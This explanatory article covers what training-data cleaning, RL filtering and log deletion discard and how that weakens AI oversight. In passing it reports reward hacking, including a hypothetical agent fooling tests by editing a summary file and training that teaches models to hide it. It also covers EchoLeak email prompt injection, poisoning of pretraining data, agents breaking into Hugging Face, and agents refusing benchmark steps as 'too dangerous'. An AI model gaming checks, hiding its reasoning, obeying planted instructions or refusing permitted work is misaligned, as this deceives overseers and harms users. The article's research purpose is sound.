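# What training-data cleaning and output filtering discard, and what that costs AI oversight

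## What does an AI pipeline throw away, and at which steps?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers build one by running data through a *pipeline*, a long sequence of steps that starts with raw text (mostly from the web), continues through several rounds of training and ends with the answer a user sees. Each item in the pipeline is a *record*, such as a web page, a prompt with its answer, or the log of an agent. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. At nearly every step, people or software remove some records because they are duplicates, badly written, harmful, unfinished or strange. A *discard* is a record that a pipeline deletes, replaces or withholds from the people who review the model.

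Most of this removal has an ordinary engineering purpose, but it matters for AI safety because a record that makes poor training material can still contain information about the model. *Oversight* is the work, done by people or by tools they direct, of finding out what a model does and why, and of correcting it. Part of that work is looking for *misalignment*, a model's tendency to pursue aims or use methods that its developers did not intend and would reject. Signs of misalignment can appear in failed runs and odd outputs, which cleaning rules target. Researchers have mostly studied one step of a pipeline at a time, so any claim about a whole pipeline is partly an inference.

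### From a crawled page to an answer

Few developers publish everything they do from collecting web pages to finishing the model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of building the institute's family of open models.

*Pretraining* is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used a blocklist of web addresses to remove spam and adult content, and simple rules to remove pages that were too short or too long, full of symbols, internally repetitive or not in English. Deduplication then removed exact copies, then near copies, then long passages that recurred across pages. This left 9.7 billion documents, without a count of how many copies each page once had.

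A classifier, a small program that sorts records into kinds, then gave every surviving page a quality score. Its examples of good text were mostly chat transcripts and answers to questions, and its examples of bad text were a sample of ordinary web pages. A high score therefore roughly means that a page resembles a helpful answer. The team cleaned its scientific PDFs differently and removed documents with sensitive personal data. The rule depends on the type of document, so a conference paper may name its authors' employers, but a bank statement with the same details is removed.

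Pretraining produces a model that continues text but does not reliably answer people. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) then trains the model to imitate chosen example answers. Many of these include a *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Ettinger and colleagues took prompts from existing collections, used other developers' models to write new answers to many of them, and dropped answers that were cut off or repetitive, failed a correctness test, or mentioned another model developer. After SFT, *preference training* uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, to make the model more likely to give the better kind. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common form.

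In *reinforcement learning* (RL) the model tries tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. One complete attempt, with its reasoning and tool use, is a *rollout*. The procedure for Olmo 3 compares a group of G rollouts on the same task and gives rollout i the advantage

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G,

which is its own reward minus the group's average. A positive advantage makes that rollout's text more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero, the model learns nothing from the group, and the software drops it. For the smaller of its two models the team also removed in advance any task that the model solved in six or more of eight trial attempts. These rules save a good deal of computing. But consider a task whose automatic checker has a hole that the model exploits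 every time. By its rewards it is indistinguishable from an easy task, and it leaves the training set as one. That follows from the arithmetic alone, whether or not it ever happened with Olmo 3. It is also a mixed result, since the rule stops the model from practising the trick and removes the rollouts that would have exposed it.

Developers then test the model, and at this step they lose information mostly by summarizing the results. Agent benchmarks typically report only pass or fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, object that this leaves out the actions, tool calls and reasoning that produced the result. An agent that fails because of a syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a whole branch of somebody's code. A *refusal*, in which a model declines all or part of a request, also gets that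 mark.

Once the model is in use, software between it and the user may block an answer, replace it with a standard message, or ask the model for another. A *monitor*, a model or program that reads records and flags those that need attention, may run alongside the model or review the logs later. The logs are eventually deleted. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for data that passes through its API, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing its usage policy. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default.

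### Noise for one purpose, evidence for another

Engineers tend to call the material they remove noise, but what counts as noise depends on the task. Sometimes the task is very specific. In *FLUX*, a pipeline for web text by Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026), one of two quality classifiers was trained to score pages higher if they resemble the practice questions of nine benchmarks. Even when the task is plain text prediction, what counts as noise depends on the size of the model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) added web pages with their words in random order to the training text. The smallest model performed worse as a result, while larger models mostly improved after enough training.

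A log that is useless for training can still be valuable for oversight. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program until its tests pass. After forty steps, the log degenerates into half-sentences alternating with error messages. The words "checker reads only summary file" appear eleven times, and the run hits its length limit with nothing submitted. The log is worthless as text to learn from, and a repetition rule would rightly drop it. It is also incomplete as an SFT example, and a benchmark would score the run as zero. But the repeated line may be the best evidence available to an investigator who wants to know whether the agent has found a way to fool the tests. In its next run, the agent might edit the summary file and pass, and the tidy log of that run might not mention how the agent came up with the trick.

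*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK AI Security Institute and several partners, includes removing incomplete agent runs among the steps for preparing a database. For the reading that follows, it recommends runs that hit token limits or met tool errors. The guide adds that what to exclude depends on the goal of the analysis, but an analyst who takes the steps in order may already have removed some of the runs worth reading. In the guide's worked example, unexpectedly low scores led the team to read the low-scoring transcripts, where they found that agents had declined key steps as "too dangerous", which explained the scores.

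For DPO training, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the better answer in each pair but deliberately left the worse one unfiltered, because they thought a faulty answer might provide a useful contrast. SFT filtering would have discarded the same faulty answer.

Most discarded web text is uninteresting boilerplate, spam and duplicates, and nobody could read all of it. But rejecting a record as training text does not mean the developer has examined it for anything else.

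### What removal can cost

The most obvious harm from discarding data is that people lose evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR afterwards set out what independent investigators of such incidents would need. According to The Decoder, the list includes complete transcripts and the ability to run classifiers over the training data to see how often similar things happened during training. A developer who had kept only successful rollouts could not fully provide either.

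*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a comparable gap around EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data. Public notices describe what happened, but without the logs and reasoning traces, outsiders cannot tell whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two faults need different fixes. The evidence at stake also includes *welfare-relevant signs*, meaning outputs or internal measurements that would bear on a model's interests if it has any, such as apparent distress or a wish to stop.

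Removing training data may also leave a model, or a monitor built from one, unable to recognise what was removed. A monitor trained on almost no examples of a certain kind of sabotage may not flag it. Mohri and colleagues cite an argument by Li and others (2025) that pretraining on toxic text gives a model better internal representations, which make toxic behaviour easier to remove later. Separate experiments are needed to test whether something similar holds for text about deception, or for models that monitor other models.

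Training can also remove a visible sign of a problem while its cause remains. Ezell and colleagues report such a finding by Baker and others (2025) on *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by a method the developers did not intend. Strong training pressure against reasoning openly about reward hacking can lead a model to hide the behaviour. Even complete logs may then be misleading, because training has changed what the model writes in them.

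These problems need different remedies and different tests. An archive of everything discarded would largely fix the loss of evidence, but it would not help a monitor that never trained on the relevant examples. Where training has hidden a cause, the archive would show only that the sign became rarer. To find out whether a filter removed an ability, researchers have to train a second model without the filter and compare the two. In *L20-Edu-135M*, Yin Li (2026) logged the reasons for rejecting about 6.7 million of 9.65 million candidate records for a small model, but notes that the counts do not show what any single filter contributed, because the project trained no such second model. To test for a hidden cause, researchers also have to look for the behaviour in a way that does not rely on the sign that vanished.

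### The case for filtering

Filtering usually makes models better, and often by a lot. Gowtham and colleagues trained small models on text from successive stages of their pipeline, and the average benchmark score rose from 41.23 after bare text extraction to 48.22 after the last classifier. Mohri and colleagues found that large models with enough training eventually do best on unfiltered text, but they estimate that for a web pool of 240 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) this might begin at around 10^30 arithmetic operations. By the usual rule of thumb, that is about a million times the computation used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model, so filtering still makes sense at today's training scales.

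Privacy is another reason to filter. A bank statement does not belong in training data, however informative it might be to an auditor. Developers also filter to prevent a model from learning certain capabilities. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that even inaccurate classifiers can suppress unwanted capabilities if the filtering is aggressive enough and the training run large enough, though it also removes some text the developer wanted the model to learn from.

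Cleaning can help oversight. Suppose a million logs contain ten real incidents, and a monitor wrongly flags one harmless log in a hundred. Reviewers then face about 10,000 false alarms. If a cleaning step first removes 900,000 harmless logs, they face about 1,000, and the ten incidents are far easier to find. This works only if the cleaning step keeps the ten incidents. If incidents tend to look like crashes, repetition or gibberish, a rule that filters out such logs will remove incidents at a higher rate than harmless logs.

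### Deleted, replaced, down-weighted or withheld

How much a discard matters depends partly on whether anyone can recover the data. Anyone can fetch an archived web page from Common Crawl again and rerun the published rules on it. A rollout is harder to recover because the model's choices are partly random and the websites and tools it used may have changed. Ezell and colleagues note that reconstructing one can require the same model version, the same runtime environment, and the same settings, such as the random seed. Some pipelines delete less than they could. Gowtham and colleagues cut bad lines out of a page where they can and keep the rest, and they store pages in other languages separately.

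Replacement swaps a record for a different one. *DataOrchestra* (2026), for example, prompts its filter model to keep a messy page if the content has value, because later steps will prune and rewrite it. This preserves more of the content than deletion would, but it destroys the original form unless somebody also stores the first version. Replacement is also harder to notice than deletion, because the record count doesn't drop and the new text looks like any other.

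Down-weighting changes how often a record appears in training. In one illustration from Olmo 3, the top 5 per cent of pages by quality appear seven times and the bottom 40 per cent not at all, which in effect deletes that 40 per cent from the training data. Because the Allen Institute publishes the cleaned pool as well as the final mix, outsiders can still inspect pages that received little weight or none. The weights are easy to change, but undoing their effect on a finished model means retraining it. Down-weighting can also hide how common something was. In one intermediate set of chat prompts for RL, a fictional character named Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, and the team capped every character at ten appearances. A reader of the capped set would still learn that users ask for role-play, but not how often.

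A withheld record still exists, but reviewers cannot see it unless they are given access before it is deleted. Some commercial arrangements combine withholding with deletion. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines *zero data retention* as not storing a customer's data after the response is returned, except where the law or action against misuse requires it. The customer may well hold a copy that the developer's reviewers never see. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements, so a reviewer can find a flag on text that is no longer stored and may be unable to check whether the flag was right.

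The largest developers disagree about how much of this loss to accept for their strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of data retention for its most capable class of models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks may be visible only across several interactions, and previews a system meant to detect them without keeping customers' content.

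A reviewer can reverse a removal only after learning that it happened. A *discard log* lists what a step removed, the rule it applied, and each item's score and source. Reviewers can use the log to find out whether there is an original to look for and where to look, but the log does not itself restore the record.

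## What do deduplication and quality filters remove from pretraining data?

A pipeline discards the most text at the pretraining stage. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) started from 5.4 billion raw entries in the Portuguese Web Archive and ended with 24.6 million documents, about one in 220. Deduplication and quality filters caused much of the loss. Deduplication removes a page because a similar one exists, so a copy of the text survives but the evidence of how it spread is lost. Quality filters remove a page because of its own features, and often no copy survives.

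### How software finds near-copies

Exact copies are easy to find. A program computes a short fingerprint from each page's text and keeps one page per fingerprint. But changing a single date changes the fingerprint, so many pipelines also use MinHash, a method Andrei Broder published in 1997, to find near-copies.

The program first tidies the text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) put everything in lower case and removed punctuation, accents and extra spaces. The program then cuts each page into short, overlapping sequences called n-grams. With n = 5, "the cat sat on the mat" becomes "the cat sat on the" and "cat sat on the mat". The similarity s of two pages is the number of different n-grams they share, divided by the number that appear on at least one of them. If two pages contain 1,000 different n-grams between them and share 750, s is 0.75.

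Comparing every pair among billions of pages would take far too long, so the program reduces each page to a short signature. It uses a hash function, which turns an n-gram into a number that looks random but is always the same for that n-gram. The program applies one hash function to every n-gram on a page and keeps only the smallest result. Among all the different n-grams on two pages, each is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the pages get the same minimum only if the n-gram with that number occurs on both. The chance of a match is therefore s, the fraction of these n-grams that the pages share. The program repeats this step with other hash functions, and the resulting list of minimums is the page's signature.

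Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, computed 112 such values per page and grouped them into b = 14 bands of r = 8 values each. Their program treats two pages as duplicates if all eight values agree in at least one band. The eight values in a given band all agree with probability s^r, so the band fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that the program marks the pair as duplicates is therefore

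P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

At the intended threshold of s = 0.75, s^r is about 0.100. Each band then fails with probability 0.900, and all 14 fail with probability 0.23, so the program catches about 77 per cent of such pairs. At s = 0.5, where pairs share only half their n-grams, s^r is 0.0039 and the program still merges about 5 per cent of them.

Using more hashes per page makes the cut-off sharper. RefinedWeb's setting of 450 bands of 20 values catches 76 per cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.75, almost the same as FineWeb's, but by the formula it marks only about 0.04 per cent of pairs with a similarity of 0.5. It needs 9,000 values per page, compared with FineWeb's 112. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 26 bands of 11 values and then calculated the real similarity of the candidate pairs, which removes accidental matches.

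The last step groups matching pairs into clusters. If page A matches C and page B matches C, Penedo and colleagues put all three in one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. If somebody edits a page every year, the first and last versions may have little in common, but the program can still put them in the same cluster because the versions in between link them.

### What merging copies loses

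Deduplication keeps one page per cluster, and pipelines choose it in different ways. Penedo and colleagues keep a random copy. The pipeline for *K2-V2* (2025), an open language model, gives priority to copies from curated sources and then to the most recent. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) also kept the newest copy, and fewer than 20 per cent of the pages collected around 2020 remained. Anyone using that corpus to study what people wrote in 2020 would mostly find pages that nobody had copied or crawled again later.

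In an invented example, 400 web pages carry near-copies of a post about a chatbot that deleted a customer's files and then reported the job as complete. The first copy appeared in March, and 350 more followed in one week in June. Twenty of the copies include an extra line in which the chatbot writes that it knew the files were needed. Deduplication keeps one copy at random, so the extra line has a 5 per cent chance of surviving. Someone who reads the cleaned corpus finds a single complaint and no sign that it was common.

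If the pipeline had stored the number 400, that reader would know how many copies were collected, but not whether they came from 400 people or from one page that a crawler visited 400 times. The count also wouldn't show the burst in June, which might be a news story spreading or a coordinated campaign. An investigator needs the address and date of each copy to tell these possibilities apart, and needs the variants themselves to recover the extra line.

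Some pipelines keep part of this information. *K2-V2* recorded statistics for each cluster and used the counts to set how often a page appears in training: three times for 2 to 5 copies, five times for 6 to 100, eight times for 101 to 1,000, and ten times above that. The post in the example would appear eight times, but so would a post with 150 copies, so the count can't be recovered from the training weight alone. Vinagre and colleagues also store a weight that rises with cluster size, but they cap it for very large clusters because these are often spam. Their software can instead keep every copy and label it with its cluster and the cluster's size.

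How much evidence deduplication removes depends on the cluster. *K2-V2* reports that small clusters typically hold successive versions of one page, such as a staff list that changes over the years, while clusters of 1,000 or more usually hold disclaimers and terms of service. Removing copies of a disclaimer hardly matters, but removing versions of a page discards part of the record of who changed what and when.

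Investigators usually ask first why a model repeats a phrase. To answer that, they need to know how often the phrase occurred in the data the model trained on, and deduplication with fixed weights makes that number easier to establish. To work out where the phrase came from and whether somebody was promoting it, they need to know how often and how widely it appeared before deduplication.

### What deduplication gains

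The best-supported benefit of deduplication is that models memorise less. *Merlin* (2026) summarises the main results. Lee and others (2022) found that removing exact repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold, and Carlini and others (2022) found that memorisation rises with the logarithm of the number of copies. Near-copies contribute about 0.8 times as much to memorisation as exact ones, so removing only exact copies leaves much of it in place. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes an experiment in which researchers retrained models on deduplicated text and found much smaller privacy risks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the data themselves. Deduplication therefore helps protect, for example, a person whose home address appears on 400 pages.

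Repeating even a small part of the training data can also make a model worse at predicting new text, according to work by Hernandez and others cited in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). That paper adds that near-copies and reworded templates remain even after aggressive deduplication. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) gives a reason to expect more removal in future. As models become more capable, two pages that make the same point in different words push training in the same direction, much as exact copies do. If developers respond by merging pages with the same meaning, they will lose the differences in wording as well as how many pages there were.

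However, more deduplication does not always give a better model. Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated 96 crawls against one another, starting with the newest, which removed up to 90 per cent of the text in the oldest ones. The resulting model was barely better than one trained without deduplication. To find out why, they trained two models on text from a 2013 crawl, one on the tenth that deduplication had kept and the other on text it had removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The kept text contained more advertisements and meaningless keyword lists. This is probably because good pages stay online, so later crawls contain them too and deduplication removes the old copy, while junk from 2013 has no later copy to match.

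They then deduplicated each crawl separately, which kept 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion and gave a clearly better model. It also preserved some evidence of how long a page had been online, because the same page could survive once in each crawl. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports a similar puzzle. A web corpus deduplicated in 16 separate parts still contained so many near-copies that a single pass over the whole would have removed 45 per cent of it. The paper suggests that either only very heavy duplication does harm, or deduplicating everything together also removes many good pages. Both explanations favour lighter deduplication, which also keeps more of the evidence.

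### How quality filters work

Heuristic rules drop a page when a simple measurement, such as its word count, falls outside a set limit. Many pipelines borrow their rules from the team that built the language model Gopher. In the version that Gowtham and colleagues used for FLUX, a page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, an average word length of three to ten characters, and at least two very common words such as "the" or "with". It fails if more than 30 per cent of its lines are duplicates, or if its most frequent two-word phrase makes up more than 20 per cent of its characters. Penedo and colleagues added a rule that drops pages where 12 per cent or fewer of the lines end with punctuation.

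None of these rules depends on what a page is about. A forum page with a malfunctioning agent's log, in which every second line is the same error message, fails the repetition rule just as spam does.

Language identification uses a small classifier to estimate the probability that a page is in a given language. A common cut-off for English is 0.65. The result for a mixed-language page can depend on how the score is calculated. Gowtham and colleagues give the example of a page with 400 bytes of English and 600 of French. Its English score is 0.70 when the classifier scores the whole page at once, but 0.38 when it scores each line and averages the results, so only the first method keeps the page.

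Perplexity filters use a language model to measure how predictable a text is. If the model gives the N tokens of a page the probabilities p_1 to p_N, the perplexity is

(p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

The filter used to build CC-100, an older multilingual corpus, kept only text with low perplexity, meaning text that a simple model trained on Wikipedia could predict well. Such a filter favours text that resembles an encyclopedia, so it can reject slang and dialect along with gibberish.

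Quality classifiers can also learn from another model's ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a large language model score 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They trained a much smaller model to reproduce the scores and kept the pages that it scored 3 or higher, which reduced 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. A test model's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46 to 57 per cent. The filter also increased the share of text about education and history and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. Models trained on the unfiltered FineWeb were generally better than those trained on FineWeb-Edu at predicting text from Reddit, 4chan and Gab, a social network popular with the far right. A model trained on the filtered text might therefore be worse at monitoring hostile or manipulative writing, although nobody tested this.

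### How much each rule removes

Gowtham and colleagues applied FLUX to 10,000 archive files from a 2025 crawl and published counts for almost every rule. The table groups the rules in the order they ran. It omits the rules for web addresses because their published counts and percentages do not agree.

| Step | Documents | Tokens | Share of starting tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed: not English (stored separately) | 156.4 million | 344.0 billion | 81.0% |
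| Removed: length, word and symbol rules | 12.6 million | 5.8 billion | 1.4% |
| Removed: unusual mix of characters | 0.2 million | 0.4 billion | 0.1% |
| Removed: repetition | 14.9 million | 19.4 billion | 4.6% |
| Removed: few common words, unclosed brackets | 6.8 million | 3.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Removed: single lines of boilerplate | about 1,200 | 1.4 billion | 0.3% |
| Removed: pages that lost over 5% of their words in line cleaning | 6.5 million | 3.0 billion | 0.7% |
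| Kept, before deduplication | 37.9 million | 37.6 billion | 8.8% |

The quality rules removed slightly more than half of the documents that passed the language step. Repetition alone accounts for 19 per cent of the documents that passed. As a share of all documents, the quality rules look minor next to the language step.

A filter that removes fewer documents can remove more tokens. The rule against short pages removed 9 million documents with 0.47 billion tokens. The rule against pages of more than 100,000 words removed only 5,969 documents, but these held 1.77 billion tokens, an average of roughly 300,000 each. They might be books, database dumps or very long program logs, but the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

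The number of documents removed also depends on the order of the steps. When Vinagre and colleagues deleted very short lines and repeated lines before running their filters, they kept 10.9 million documents from a test collection instead of 9.2 million, with the same thresholds. Removal counts therefore apply to one sequence of rules, and a page that a rule rejects in one pipeline may pass the same rule in another.

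### Are the removed pages worthless?

Vinagre and colleagues tested this by measuring how well four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, could predict the removed text. For each of three groups of heuristic rules, they took the 10,000 removed documents that scored worst on the measure that had led to their removal. They compared these with 10,000 random documents that had passed the filters.

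Two groups of rules, covering features such as punctuation, word length and symbols, removed text that was harder to predict than the filtered output. The researchers take this as confirmation that the removed text was low quality. The repetition rules removed the most predictable text of all, since a model can easily predict a line that has already appeared several times. A perplexity filter with only an upper limit would therefore have kept these pages.

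This is evidence that the rules catch strange text, but strange text may still be useful, since an unusual but truthful report can be hard to predict. The sample contained only the most extreme cases, so we can infer little from it about pages that barely failed, where mistakes are most likely.

Other researchers have studied whose pages the filters remove. C4, a widely used corpus drawn from a 2019 crawl, excludes every page that contained a word from a list of "bad words". Dodge and others audited the corpus in 2021 and found that the filtering was associated with fewer terms for groups that face discrimination. Some newer pipelines have abandoned the list. Gowtham and colleagues tried it, then replaced it with rules that remove individual lines of boilerplate. Their final version kept 16 per cent more tokens than an earlier one with the list and scored higher on benchmarks, though they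 had also changed other rules.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports, then compared seven filters on samples from a 2024 crawl, counting how many mentions of named people each filter removed. The C4 word list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. Among people from formerly colonised countries and minorities, it removed 3.0 per cent of mentions of women and 1.6 per cent of mentions of men. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, which explains part of the difference. The study covers only people with an entry in Wikidata, an open database of facts, so it does not show how the filters treat pages about ordinary people.

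The same study found that quality filters left most harmful text in place. A classifier trained to prefer pages like Wikipedia removed 15 per cent of sentences but kept more than 90 per cent of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. Filters designed to detect harm also disagreed with one another. One toxicity classifier flagged only 36 per cent of the sentences that another had flagged. A developer who wants to remove harmful text as a safety measure therefore needs a separate filter, and the choice of filter determines which harms it covers.

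### Training without filters

If models can learn from unfiltered text, developers have less reason to discard it. Mohri and colleagues tested this with models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and let training repeat each sample many times. On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter required only two common English words and left 50 per cent of the tokens. The strictest, a full modern pipeline, left 2.1 per cent.

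The models were tested on how well they predicted text from three clean collections, the kind of text that filters are supposed to favour. Raw text gave the worst results after little training, but with enough training, models of 330 million parameters and above did better when trained on raw text than on any filtered version. The smallest model trained on raw text showed no sign of catching up with its counterparts trained on four of the five filtered versions.

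Larger samples required much more training before the raw text outperformed the filtered text. With a billion-parameter model, the raw text outperformed one standard filtered version after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens, and ten through 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, it never did so on the largest sample. The projected 10^30 operations for the whole crawl are about 2,000 times the researchers' estimate for the largest current pretraining runs.

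The strictest filter left only about 14 million of the 670 million tokens, which put the model at a disadvantage because it had to be trained repeatedly on the same small collection. The researchers intended this, because they wanted to study a future in which computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. The samples were also too small to contain many duplicates, so the experiment is not evidence against deduplication.

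The researchers point out that some text would do harm at any scale, such as many pages that state a false capital for France. They searched the crawl for pages relevant to questions in four academic subjects and found that pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least ten to one. So ordinary junk is rarely wrong in a consistent direction, unlike text that somebody has planted on purpose.

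### Planted text and the later investigator

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much planted text gets through a modern pipeline. They inserted test passages into archived copies of web pages, without touching any live site, and ran them through the published filters for Olmo 3. Of the pages that still contained the passage after text extraction, 28.8 per cent passed the heuristic rules. Of those, 40.4 per cent passed the language rules, and of the remainder 47.1 per cent passed the quality classifier. Together that is

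0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.055,

or 5.5 per cent. Deduplication of whole pages made no difference. Allowing for pages that could not have carried the passage and for text lost in extraction, the researchers estimate that 0.13 per cent of crawled pages could bring planted text into the final corpus. That may be enough to matter, since they cite a finding by Souly and others (2025) that about 250 documents can give a model a hidden behaviour, whatever its size.

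The filters removed most of the planted text, but largely because of the length, language or layout of the pages it was on. Comparable unaltered pages passed at a rate of 7.2 per cent, not much more often than the altered ones.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on data in which passages favouring one company over a competitor made up 0.1 per cent of the text. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured that company in 71.5 per cent of test questions, compared with 52.5 per cent for a model trained without the passages. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference fell from 19 percentage points to less than 3, so an investigator who tested only the finished model could easily miss it. In another test, a language model rewrote the planted texts, as some pipelines do with web pages. About two-thirds of the false or slanted claims kept their meaning, so a search for the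 original wording could miss claims that were still there.

Suppose a developer adds a filter that deletes suspicious pages and keeps no log of them. Of 10,000 pages from one campaign, the filter catches 9,500. This helps, because the model trains on only the remaining 500. A year later, users notice that the model recommends a certain product for no good reason. An investigator now has to find those 500 pages among billions, and they are the ones that looked least suspicious. The deleted pages would have supplied phrases to search for, and their addresses and dates would have shown that there was a campaign. Without them, the investigator may find a few dozen odd pages and attribute them to chance.

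A discard log with each page's address and date would preserve most of that evidence without returning any pages to the training data. It would not restore pages from the developer's own crawl, where the deleted copy may have been the only one. Outsiders may not even know that a filter existed. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, mentioned no method for filtering harmful text.

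Graf and colleagues propose, among other defences, comparing versions of the same page from different crawls and flagging those where outside contributors have added text. This requires the older version, which a pipeline that keeps only the newest copy of each page will have deleted. Developers using such a pipeline would have to run the check before deduplication or go back to the raw archive.

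## What happens when harmful text, or text about misaligned AI, is left out of training?

Developers who add a separate filter for harmful text hope the model will write fewer insults or be unable to help somebody build a weapon. The usual objection is that a model must see examples of harm to recognise it. If so, a filtered model would be a poor monitor, and it might also be harder to correct because it would not have learned clearly what to avoid. Experiments support this objection for toxic language but mostly contradict it for dangerous technical knowledge. Researchers know much less about the effect of removing descriptions of AI systems that deceive their developers, although these descriptions matter more for oversight than the other two kinds of text.

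### Toxic language

Much of the later work starts from an experiment by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They scored documents with Perspective API, a tool that estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to contain insults, profanity or threats. They removed documents that scored above a threshold and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. On the web corpus C4, the strictest threshold left 61 per cent of the data. They also tried the opposite, removing only the least toxic documents, about 8 per cent of the data.

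The researchers tested how well each model recognised toxic text after fine-tuning them all on the same labelled examples of offensive or hateful posts, so any systematic difference in the scores came from pretraining. The most heavily filtered models wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it. The models whose pretraining data had only the least toxic documents removed were the best at recognising it on every test set.

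The loss of recognition was probably modest. In a related test, removing all the books from the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, made a model write 6.2 per cent less toxic text and lowered its recognition score by 1.3 per cent. Books scored high for toxicity because they contain a lot of swearing and sex, but a quality classifier also rated them highly. A toxicity filter can therefore remove some of the best-written text in a collection.

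Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* whether toxic text also makes a model easier to correct. They kept the clean text fixed at about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5. They trained two models of about a billion parameters on each mixture, using different random seeds.

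Li and colleagues then fitted a probe to each attention head, a small component that moves information between words. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes while processing the text. These probes predicted whether human annotators had called a statement toxic. Their average accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in the model trained with none. The 4chan-trained model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters because the team's correction method works through the best heads. It had also trained on more text overall, which may explain part of the difference.

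A toy experiment suggests why exposure helps. A network often represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. They trained tiny networks with M = 4 dimensions on N = 12 sequences, each counting as one concept. However a network arranges them, the most entangled concept must score at least

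√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43.

The concepts with little training data were the most entangled. As the researchers added examples, the entanglement fell towards the average for the other concepts. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has rarely read toxic text will have a representation of toxicity that overlaps almost completely with that of an unrelated concept, and suppressing either will damage the other.

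*Steering*, one such attempt, shifts the activations of selected heads away from the direction associated with toxicity while the model writes. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths. In the table, toxicity is scored from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and a lower prediction loss means the model better predicts ordinary web text.

| Training text | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
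|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean only | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it became less toxic on the ToxiGen prompts than the clean model did with strong steering, and it lost much less fluency. On the other prompts, the clean model with strong steering was less toxic than the 4chan model with weak steering. Strong steering made both models much less fluent. It raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which corresponds to a rise in perplexity from about 14 to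 25.

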